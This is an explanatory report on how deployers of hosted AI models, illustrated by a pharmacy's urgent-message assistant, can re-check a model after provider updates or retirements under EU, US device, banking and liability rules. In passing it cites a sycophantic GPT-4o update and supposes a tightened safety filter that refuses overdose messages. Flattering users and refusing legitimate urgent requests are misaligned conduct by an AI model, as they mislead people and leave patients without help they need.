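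The pharmacy has to choose the rule in advance. If it ran 3,000 tests, saw one miss and only then decided to add the other 1,750, a model at the limit would have nearly an 8 per cent chance of passing, because it would get two attempts. Medical device regulators can approve some such plans before the change happens.

For routine answers, single cases are a poor basis for a gate. Ma and colleagues found that 10.9 per cent of predictions flipped from right to wrong across the GPT-3.5 updates they studied, so a gate that failed on any such flip would block almost every release. They recommend testing "slices", or groups of similar cases, and failing a slice only when its score drops by more than a set amount. In one of their two datasets, 90 per cent of the flips were on toxic discussions, which made up less than half of the data.

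They also advise keeping a record of which prompt produced each result. On one of their datasets, the prompt that had worked best through several updates scored 8.7 points below another prompt after the last update. The pharmacy may likewise need new instructions for a new model, and any evidence it then gathers applies only to that model with those instructions.

Slices can also help with Claim A by showing where the failures are, although a slice of 150 messages is far too small to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. If all six of the new model's misses came from 150 messages about swelling in the throat, the model would be missing 4 per cent of that group. The pharmacy could then add "swelling" and "throat" to its word search, write new test messages and run the gate again.

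## What does AI and product law require when a model changes?

EU law gives the pharmacy a right to up-to-date documentation about the model it uses, but no clear right to a warning before the model's behaviour changes. From late 2027, it will require some deployers and model providers to agree in writing on the information they exchange, and a deployer can try to negotiate a notice period as part of that agreement. If a change injures a patient, new liability rules may let the patient claim compensation from the pharmacy or the model provider.

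The EU's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from their familiar meanings. The provider of an AI system is whoever makes it, and the deployer is whoever uses it under its own authority. The pharmacy chain built its assistant and also runs it, so it is both. Below, "system provider" means the company that builds a product on a model, to distinguish it from the model provider.

### What applies in December 2026

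The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most AI products, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. National authorities gained powers over other parts of the Act that day, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that enforcement can start only where a country has set up its authority.

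The rules for high-risk systems would help a deployer more, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The amending law, called the Digital Omnibus, is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices.

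The pharmacy's assistant could fall into either group. Annex III includes systems for triaging patients in emergency health care, and the assistant separates urgent messages from routine ones. The pharmacy might argue that the assistant only explains leaflets and passes everything else to a pharmacist. If the assistant is neither a triage system nor a medical device, most of the high-risk rules will never apply to it.

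| Duty | Who owes it | In force in December 2026? | Does it give deployers advance notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date documentation (Article 53) | Model provider | Yes, but from August 2027 for models marketed before August 2025 | No |
| Continuous assessment of systemic risk (Article 55) | Provider of one of the most advanced models | Yes, with the same exception | No |
| Written agreement (Article 25(4)) | System provider and its supplier | No | Only if the agreement includes it |
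| New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43(4)) | System provider | Formally yes, with no practical effect yet | No |
| Monitoring and reporting (Article 26) | Deployer | No | No |

The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but not the section containing Article 43(4). Because the postponed sections define a high-risk system and set the requirements it has to meet, there is nothing to reassess under Article 43(4) for now.

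### Documentation for those who build on a model

Article 53 of the EU AI Act contains the main duty in force. It requires a model provider to draw up documentation, keep it up to date, and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may protect its trade secrets.

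Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, size and architecture, the format and maximum length of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data. It does not require test results or a list of changes. Test results go in a separate technical file, which the model provider shows to authorities on request. The pharmacy therefore would not learn from the Annex XII information how often a new version misses an overdose.

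The wording also does little to ensure that customers get timely notice of a change. A model provider can "make available" a revised document by posting it on its website and leaving customers to find it. The duty to "keep up to date" has no deadline, and in ordinary usage a document is up to date if it describes the current model. A provider that retrained its model and corrected the document later the same day would have a good argument that it had complied.

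The duty also applies to the model, but many of the changes that could break Claim A (fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000 missed) are to components around it, such as the safety classifier. The pharmacy could argue that nobody can understand a hosted model's limitations without knowing what its classifier blocks. The model provider could answer that the classifier is a separate product component. Article 53 doesn't settle whether the duty extends to the classifier.

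Providers of models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless the model is classified as having systemic risk. The exemption matters less when a model changes, because a deployer who runs its own copy decides when to replace it.

The Act can also cause upstream changes. It requires companies to mark the output of text and image generators in a machine-readable way, and the Omnibus gave them until 2 December 2026 to do so for generators already on the market. That deadline may be why Anthropic's changelog listed watermarks for three Claude models in early November. The Act does not require companies to tell deployers whether the marking affects a model's answers.

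### When is a changed model still the same model?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model much more broadly than a single snapshot. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training that builds its general abilities. Anything the same company does to the model afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The guidelines don't bind model providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

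On this reading, the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 and the version OpenAI restored a few days later were the same model. The Commission chose a broad definition because techniques such as distillation and quantisation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Under this definition, the provider's duties continue after the first release. The provider has to maintain the documentation and, for the most advanced models, keep assessing systemic risk. But one set of documents can cover many snapshots that behave differently, and the pharmacy's evidence is about only one of them.

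The test is different when somebody else modifies the model. A company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. As a rough guide, that means using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for the most advanced models is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes changes this large as exceptional, and training on a few thousand pharmacy messages would fall far below the threshold. The original provider can use any amount of computing power on further training and still have the same model, unless it does a new large pre-training run.

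Providers of models marketed before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers the model's whole life, so a snapshot released in 2026 could still qualify if the provider derived it from a model marketed before the 2025 date.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out specific steps for meeting these duties. It is voluntary, but the Commission regards it as a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance and focuses on checking whether signatories follow it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

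Under the transparency chapter, a signatory updates its documentation when something relevant changes and keeps earlier versions for ten years. It also publishes contact details and normally answers within 14 days when companies that build on its models request information they need to integrate the model or comply with the Act. This could help a deployer that can't explain an alarm from its monitoring. The pharmacy could ask whether the model provider changed a filter on a certain day, but the provider might dispute that the pharmacy needs to know, and about 40 patients would send urgent messages during a 14-day wait.

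The safety chapter requires each signatory to give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, a report explaining why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. Before releasing a deliberate change that would materially undermine that explanation, the signatory must complete a new assessment. But the report does not go to customers, and it covers large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. A tighter self-harm filter would not weaken the case that those risks are acceptable, so it would not require a new assessment even if it blocked every message about an overdose.

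Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way. The Commission warns that these companies may receive more requests for information, including about modifications made over a model's life. Here too, the regulator might learn about a change that customers are never told about.

A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office that the model provider has broken the Act. The complaint must give reasons, and the office can then demand information, evaluate the model, order a recall or impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The pharmacy could complain if its provider left the documentation out of date for months. It would first have to show that the Act required disclosure if it wanted to complain about an undisclosed classifier change.

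### Written agreements for high-risk systems

Article 25(4) comes closest to a right to notice. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies one of its parts to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The original version covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The Omnibus added "AI model", which removes most of the doubt about whether a company like OpenAI or Anthropic is covered. The Omnibus also made a breach punishable by fines. The exemption for open-source suppliers does not extend to general-purpose models.

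The pharmacy would have a strong argument that the agreement must include notice of changes, because a high-risk system has to stay accurate throughout its life and a system provider can't ensure that if someone else alters the model without telling it. But the article sets no notice period and doesn't list the kinds of change that matter. A model provider could promise notice of "material" changes in its standard terms for every customer, and a pharmacy chain would have little power to negotiate a better definition.

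Another part of Article 25 covers companies that turn a general product into a high-risk one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it to filter job applicants. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

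Access for testing would help the pharmacy, particularly if it included a new classifier before launch. But the original provider can avoid the whole duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious provider might put this in its terms of service, and the pharmacy would then have to find another supplier or break its contract.

### When does a new model require a new assessment?

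A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this assessment itself. Under Article 43(4), the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

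The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* sets a lower bar: a change that *may* affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, is enough. A new underlying model seems at least as important as a new operating system. The recital exempts systems that keep learning in use, if their provider planned and assessed the changes in advance. A model that its supplier replaces from time to time is not learning in that sense, so the pharmacy would do better to rely on the words "foresee or plan" in the main definition.

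CERRE considers a case similar to the pharmacy's, in which the vendor of a recruitment tool replaces its underlying general-purpose model with a newer version and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. CERRE concludes that what the law requires depends on what the provider anticipated in the first assessment. System providers therefore have a reason to write that assessment broadly. The pharmacy could state in advance that it will replace the model from time to time, and that each replacement must pass its 3,000 urgent tests and a pharmacist's review of every routine error. A vague sentence allowing for "future model upgrades" should not be enough, because it sets no standard for judging the new version.

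The Act gives no figure for how much worse a system may become before the change counts as substantial. *Modification Threshold Framework*, a compliance guide, recommends a shift of more than 0.03 in AUC, a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, as a starting threshold. That would be far too coarse for the pharmacy. When the output is yes or no, as with the code word, AUC is the average of the share of urgent messages caught and the share of routine messages correctly left alone. If the assistant went from missing no urgent messages to missing 1 in 100, ten times the limit in Claim A, its AUC would fall by only 0.005.

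A planned change can also disrupt systems that nobody has modified. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores each patient's risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthetic and to set alarm levels on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it had declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems now receive scores on a scale they were never tested with. The update is probably not a substantial modification. Article 25(4) may not apply either, because the hospital connected the systems and none of the vendors supplies another.

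It is also unclear who made the modification when the change comes from upstream. Article 25(1) makes any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider. Under a literal reading, a model provider whose update broke the pharmacy's compliance could take over the pharmacy's legal duties. A court would probably reject that reading, since the model provider changed its own service and may never have heard of the assistant. The Commission has not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

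### How a retirement can end an exemption

High-risk systems already in use when the new rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. In the original Act, a significant change means essentially the same as a substantial modification.

This creates a problem for products built on hosted models, because an exempt system has had no first assessment in which its provider could plan for changes. CERRE similarly points out that general-purpose systems lack an assessed baseline to compare a new version with. Any upstream change that affected compliance could therefore end the exemption, and the system provider would have to meet all the requirements at once. The Omnibus refers to systems "subject to" significant design changes but does not specify whose changes count.

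The exemption gives a deployer a reason to stay on an old model, but the model provider decides how long it can.

### What deployers have to monitor

Article 26 will require the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the system provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must stop using it and inform the system provider and the authorities without undue delay. The deployer must report a serious incident immediately.

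These reports go from the deployer to the system provider and the regulator. The article does not require the company that changed the model to inform the people who rely on it. The pharmacy is both deployer and system provider, so it would in effect be reporting to itself. The logs could still help it find the day replies began to change.

### Liability when a change injures someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed or first used after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules it replaces do not mention software. The new directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless.

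Several parts of it bear on model updates:

- **Later defects.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the matter was within its control.
- **Component makers.** If a defective component makes a product defective, its maker is liable alongside the product's manufacturer, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. A component can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work, which describes a hosted model well.
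- **Control over other companies' updates.** A manufacturer has control if it authorises or consents to another company supplying an update. A pharmacy that accepts terms allowing the model provider to change the service may have consented to every such change, including those it never hears about.
- **Evidence.** A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

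Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of private data. The pharmacy could not use it to recover the cost of repeating 6,000 tests. If the pharmacy compensated a patient, it might recover the money from the model provider under national law, unless their contract prevented it. The directive also does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help a founder who lost an investment because of the kind of bias Facchini measured.

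Liability for wrong information is harder to establish. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive likewise excludes information as such. A company could try to use that reasoning to defend a lawsuit over a wrong dose, which would be a failure of the pharmacy's Claim B (accurate routine answers). The patient's lawyer would answer that software that generates advice for one person differs from a printed article. A missed handover to a pharmacist, which would be a failure of Claim A, is more clearly a malfunction, so a patient injured by one would have an easier case.

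Liability gives model providers a financial reason to warn customers about risky changes, but it comes too late for the first patient.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the release date, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

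The law requires publication no later than the change, a stricter deadline than Article 53 sets, though publishing on the day of release would satisfy it. The law does not define a substantial modification. A new snapshot might qualify, but a retuned classifier probably would not, since the weights stay the same.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and its duties are due to start on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These reports would not be meant for a pharmacy's customers, and an assistant that missed a few overdoses would probably not meet the definition of a serious safety incident.

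Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI did more to meet deployers' needs. As passed, it required developers to give deployers the documentation they need for an impact assessment. Deployers had to repeat that assessment every year, and within 90 days after an "intentional and substantial modification" became available, so they could use the new version before assessing it. The law also covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and access to health care, not missed emergencies. Colorado's legislature has since reopened the law, first to postpone it to June 2026, so the 2024 wording is safer to treat as an example of such a duty than as the rule in force.

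### The pharmacy under two changes

Suppose the pharmacy launches its assistant in an EU country on 14 December 2026. In February 2027, its model provider tightens the self-harm filter without announcing the change. A patient who has taken thirty tablets gets a refusal, closes the page and suffers liver damage.

The AI Act did not clearly oblige anyone to warn the pharmacy. Article 53 covers the model, the Code's risk report covers large-scale harm, and the rule on written agreements has not taken effect. Once its own tests reveal the problem, the pharmacy can ask the model provider what changed. If the provider signed the Code's transparency chapter, the pharmacy can expect an answer in about two weeks.

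The patient can sue both companies under the new liability rules, because the assistant went into service after 9 December. The pharmacy might argue that it did not control the filter, but it had agreed to terms that let the provider change the service. The provider also has a defence, because a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the product around the component. That defence could succeed if the provider's API marked the reply as a refusal and the pharmacy's software ignored the mark, but it would be much weaker if the refusal looked like any other answer.

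The second change is a retirement. Suppose the assistant counts as an emergency triage system and runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic does not expect to retire before late September 2027. Suppose also that on 2 December 2027, the day the high-risk rules begin to apply to such systems, Anthropic announces that it will retire the model 60 days later, on 31 January 2028.

The notice is lawful because the AI Act sets no minimum notice period. The assistant was in service before the rules began, so it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing the model may well count as a significant change. If it does, the pharmacy would have to write the technical documentation, set up a quality management system and carry out its first conformity assessment before the new model could answer a patient, in addition to the 77 days of work it already needs to replace a model. The assistant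 would have kept its exemption if the pharmacy had switched to the same replacement in November.

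## How do medical-device and bank rules treat a supplier's change?

Medical-device makers and banks have used other companies' software for decades. Their regulators hold them responsible for that software, whether or not they can control it. They must know what they are using, check changes and, under some rules, get the supplier's written promise to notify them of changes. This works well for software that a firm installs on its own computers, but the supplier of a hosted model can change it before the firm has checked the change, and the firm may never hear of it.

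### Software of unknown provenance

If the pharmacy chain offers its assistant in the United States, the assistant might count as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that analyses a patient's own details and recommends treatment, as its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains. The pharmacy chain would then be the device's "manufacturer", and the model provider would be its supplier.

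Most makers of medical software follow an international standard, IEC 62304, which the FDA recognises. Its term for a ready-made component that nobody developed for medical use is "software of unknown provenance". A hosted language model fits that description. The manufacturer has four main duties:

- **Identification.** It records the component's name, its maker and a unique designation, such as a version number or release date.
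- **Requirements.** If a failure could injure someone, it writes down what the component has to do and what it needs in order to run.
- **Known faults.** For the same devices, it reads the supplier's published list of faults in that version and checks whether any could endanger a patient.
- **Changes.** It plans how to evaluate the supplier's upgrades and fixes. It approves each change before making it, and analyses whether the change could create a new hazard or weaken an existing safeguard.

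A pinned snapshot gives the pharmacy a designation for the model's weights, but providers don't usually publish version numbers for their safety classifiers and routers. The lack of a full list of known faults is a bigger problem. The maker of a dose calculator can report that version 4.2 rounds some patients' weights wrongly. A model provider can report outages and bugs, but it has no list of the overdose messages that a snapshot will fail to recognise.

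The duty to analyse changes is based on the assumption that the manufacturer decides when to install them. That is true of an ordinary software library, which stays on the pharmacy's computers until somebody replaces it. With a hosted model, the pharmacy may be able to analyse a change only after it has taken effect.

In 2024, the FDA applied its existing guidance on off-the-shelf software by analogy to general-purpose models. The guidance accepts that a device manufacturer using such software "generally gives up software life cycle control", but the manufacturer remains responsible for the device's continued safety.

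### The supplier's promise to give notice

ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at medical-device makers, requires a manufacturer's purchasing information to include, "as applicable", a written agreement about supplier changes. Under this agreement, the supplier must notify the manufacturer before making any change that affects the purchased product's ability to meet the manufacturer's specified purchase requirements.

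The standard has been part of US law since 2 February 2026, when the FDA's new Quality Management System Regulation took effect. The previous US rule called for an agreement on notice "where possible" and did not require the notice to come before the change.

The buyer's requirements determine which changes a supplier must report, so this approach suits a deployer with an unusual need. The pharmacy could require the service to deliver messages about overdoses to the model and return the code word intact. The provider would then have to notify the pharmacy of a stricter classifier that blocked those messages, even if it considered the change a small improvement.

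But the provider may not realise that a change affects the pharmacy, so the agreement would work better if it required notice of every change to listed components, such as classifiers and sampling code.

The pharmacy is responsible for obtaining the agreement. The regulation exempts companies that only make components, so an FDA inspector could fault the pharmacy for a missing agreement but could not use the regulation to make the provider sign one.

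ISO 13485 also requires a manufacturer that becomes aware of a change in a purchased product to determine whether it affects the device, so a silent update does not trigger this duty. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a related gap under the new regulation: design changes trigger fresh verification after release, but a generative AI product may drift without a design change.

### Predetermined change control plans

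A manufacturer usually needs a new FDA decision before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For most moderate-risk devices the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers.

A manufacturer can avoid the repeat application by including a predetermined change control plan in its application for the device. The plan describes future changes, which the manufacturer can make once the FDA has reviewed and approved the plan. In 2022, Congress confirmed the FDA's authority to approve such plans. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, described their three parts at a public meeting in November 2024. The last column of the table shows what the pharmacy might write.

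| Part | What the FDA expects | The pharmacy's version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail for the FDA to judge the changed device | Replace the pinned snapshot with a newer one from the same provider |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and release the change, with pass marks set in advance | At most 1 miss in 4,750 new urgent messages, a pharmacist's review of every routine error, and a staged release |
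| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks | A more cautious model could overload the pharmacists' queue, so the release stops above 20 conversations an hour |

The pharmacy could easily provide the second and third parts, but the first would be difficult. Paulsen said the planned changes must be specific enough to verify and validate, and must keep the device within its intended use. A company that trains its own model can promise to retrain it on more scans from the same type of scanner. The pharmacy, by contrast, would be asking for approval of a snapshot that may not exist yet and whose training the provider may never disclose. The FDA might accept strict tests in place of those details, since the pharmacy would run them before any patient used the new snapshot, but a manufacturer could not count on that.

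The pharmacy can hardly write a plan for a change it doesn't choose or see, because it cannot describe the change in advance or test it before release. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, companies must make the authorised changes exactly as planned. A manufacturer cannot ensure this when another company makes the changes.

A plan would still help when a provider retires a model. Without one, the pharmacy would need the FDA's 90 days on top of the 77 it already needs, or 167 days in total. That would have left only 16 days to spare when OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement, and it is far more than Anthropic's 60 days of notice.

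### What the FDA has said about general-purpose models

In November 2024 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how it should regulate devices built on generative AI. Paulsen told the meeting that the FDA had by then authorised 950 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI or adapted while in use. The FDA had warned in its briefing paper that manufacturers might struggle to get information about a general-purpose model's design, training methods or data. A change to the model's data could bias the finished device or affect its intended use.

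According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the advisers wanted manufacturers of such devices to provide information about the underlying model where they could, and to find ways to reduce the uncertainty where they could not. They did not propose a ban, but they thought a monitoring plan would matter more when little was known about the model. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, suggested monitoring each device's output and separately validating any change to the underlying model.

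Somebody also asked how manufacturers, health-record companies and clinicians should share responsibility. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024), FDA official Sonja Fulmer answered that device manufacturers are the ones within the agency's purview. This explains much of the FDA's approach. It can demand more monitoring from the pharmacy, but has no comparable power over a company that sells a general-purpose model.

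The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss mental-health devices, and considered a hypothetical prescription app that would use a language model to treat adults with depression. The advisers wanted strong monitoring after release because the models change continually, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Speakers disagreed about whether monitoring could be enough. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, thought a system that changes constantly was nearly impossible to evaluate. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth built a therapy chatbot, thought developers should test continuously while the FDA audited how they did it.

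Jacobson's arrangement would suit a developer that controls its own model. A manufacturer using a model hosted by a supplier could test just as often, but it could not postpone an update that failed its tests. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, added that deployers usually carry the liability, because technology companies have nothing like the malpractice arrangements that doctors have.

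### The 2026 discussion paper

The FDA addressed the subject again on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper containing 26 questions. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA recognises that a third-party model can influence a device's refusals and the format of its output. Changes in these two behaviours are the most likely to invalidate the pharmacy's Claim A (that fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent messages are missed).

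Question 24 of the FDA's discussion paper asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes that a model's developer makes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists contracts and technical controls as possible answers. The manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device, because the FDA does not consider evaluating the model alone sufficient. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for managing changes that range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation would be hard to apply to a hosted model unless the provider could keep the old version running for that customer.

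The paper's most useful idea for deployers is a master file for general-purpose models, through which a model provider would give the FDA confidential information about its model. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the provider's permission. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists failures in health care, guardrails and "update notification commitments" among the suggested contents. The FDA could then examine details that a provider would not show the pharmacy.

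Filing would be voluntary, though, and the FDA asks what would make the scheme useful when model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". And a commitment in a confidential file would help the pharmacy only if the provider sent the notices to its customers.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, strongly supports this. In 2024 it asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing a model without notice. For the pharmacy, running its 3,000 urgent tests every night would cost about $9,900 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices used earlier. If a classifier began blocking every overdose message just after one run, the next run would catch it a day later, too late to protect the about three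 patients who would have sent urgent messages in between.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade, because in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do so even where its guidance allows. The discussion paper is not guidance and changes no rules. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

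Manufacturers have little precedent to work from in the meantime. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But according to Innolitics, the FDA had cleared UpDoc, which it describes as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, on 23 December 2025. A model update to such a product can change how the software interprets what a patient says, but not the rules for what happens next. The pharmacy's plain word search works on the same principle. Innolitics does not describe how UpDoc handles a change to its language model, so its account gives other manufacturers no update procedure to copy.

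### US banks: new guidance with a gap

Banks often buy the statistical models they use to decide who gets a loan or which payments look fraudulent. From 2011, under a letter known as SR 11-7, US supervisors expected banks to ask vendors for test results and evidence of how they had developed their models, and to validate material changes. If a vendor kept its code secret, the bank was to rely more on testing the model's outputs. It also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model.

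That method would suit a hosted language model quite well, because it assumes that the customer cannot inspect the model. But on 17 April 2026, the federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

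The new guidance keeps a section on vendors for the models it covers. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the guidance's principles still apply when a bank cannot validate a vendor's model or the developer withholds information. If the vendor customises the model for the bank, the bank should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but will do so if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

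A bank might use a hosted language model to find reports of stolen cards in customers' messages. If the model misses a report, the thief can keep using the card. The new model-risk guidance would not cover this system, though the bank would still have to operate safely. The agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships is more relevant. It advises a bank with little bargaining power to identify the risks the contract leaves it with and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, the bank can look for another supplier or do the work itself.

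### EU banks: contract terms the law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It sets minimum terms for their contracts with technology suppliers, and a hosted model fits its broad definition of a technology service.

Every contract must describe the service and its service levels, require the supplier to help when an incident occurs, and set out termination rights with minimum notice periods. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, the contract must also include:

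- precise performance targets, so that the bank can act quickly when the supplier misses them
- notice of any development that might materially affect the supplier's ability to meet those targets
- rights for the bank and its regulators to inspect and audit the supplier
- an adequate transition period at the end of the contract, during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

These terms are stronger than the device rules, but they were written more for outages and cyberattacks than for changes in a model's answers. Suppose the stolen-card bank's contract promises 99.9 per cent availability and answers within two seconds. If the provider added a classifier that blocks messages about theft, the service would still meet both targets, so the provider would not have to give notice. The bank would need a target for behaviour, such as flagging at least 995 of 1,000 agreed test messages.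 The provider could reasonably object that the result also depends on the bank's instructions. As with the pharmacy, notice of changes to listed components is probably easier to agree on.

The transition period has a similar weakness, because it applies when the contract ends, and retiring one model leaves the contract in force. The bank should therefore define the service as access to a named snapshot, so that the transition period also applies when the provider withdraws that snapshot.

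### When the provider refuses

| Rule | Who bears the duty | Leverage over the model provider | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Device manufacturer | None beyond its value as a customer | Add safeguards outside the model, or use a component it can freeze |
| ISO 13485 in US law | Device manufacturer | It can point to a legal requirement that other device makers share | Justify going without the agreement and rely on its own controls, or change supplier |
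| Change control plan | Device manufacturer | None, because the plan binds only the manufacturer | Limit the plan to changes it makes itself, and apply to the FDA for other significant ones |
| US bank guidance | Bank | Its bargaining power; regulators can also examine some bank suppliers | Accept the remaining risk, change supplier or do the work itself |
| DORA | Financial firm | All EU financial firms need the same terms, and regulators oversee critical suppliers | Keep the service out of critical functions, or change supplier |

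DORA gives a customer the most leverage because the customer cannot legally drop the notice clause. A bank that merely prefers notice may give it up for a lower price, but a bank that needs the clause for a critical function cannot sign without it. A provider that refuses the clause therefore loses that critical-function business from every bank in the EU.

The EU's financial supervisors also oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. They can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using one. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

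A bank that cannot get the required terms from a model's developer might therefore buy the same model through one of those cloud providers, which are used to such contracts. The contract would then cover audit rights and a transition period for the provider's own service, but the bank's notice of a change to the model itself would still depend on what the developer had agreed to tell the provider.

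## Should providers have to support deployers' re-assessment?

An EU bank can tell a technology supplier that the law requires the bank to obtain certain contract terms. The pharmacy usually can't, so it accepts the model provider's standard terms, which do little to help it re-assess a model that has changed. Whether the law should require more depends on the kind of help. Some kinds would place almost no burden on a provider, but others would tie up scarce computers or delay urgent fixes.

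### What the standard contracts promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for evaluating whether the model's answers suit the customer's use. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not warrant that it will be accurate or uninterrupted. If Anthropic changes the terms, the customer normally has 30 days before the changes apply. The main terms give no such period when Anthropic retunes a classifier, and they have no clause on changes to models.

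Anthropic promises in its technical documentation to keep a snapshot's weights fixed and to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. But its main terms disclaim any warranty they don't expressly contain, so the pharmacy might struggle to enforce those promises. Anthropic can also end the whole contract on only 30 days' notice.

Under the May 2025 text of OpenAI's services agreement, OpenAI must email the customer if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, which requires 30 days' written notice. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found the same right to leave in the version dated 1 January 2026.

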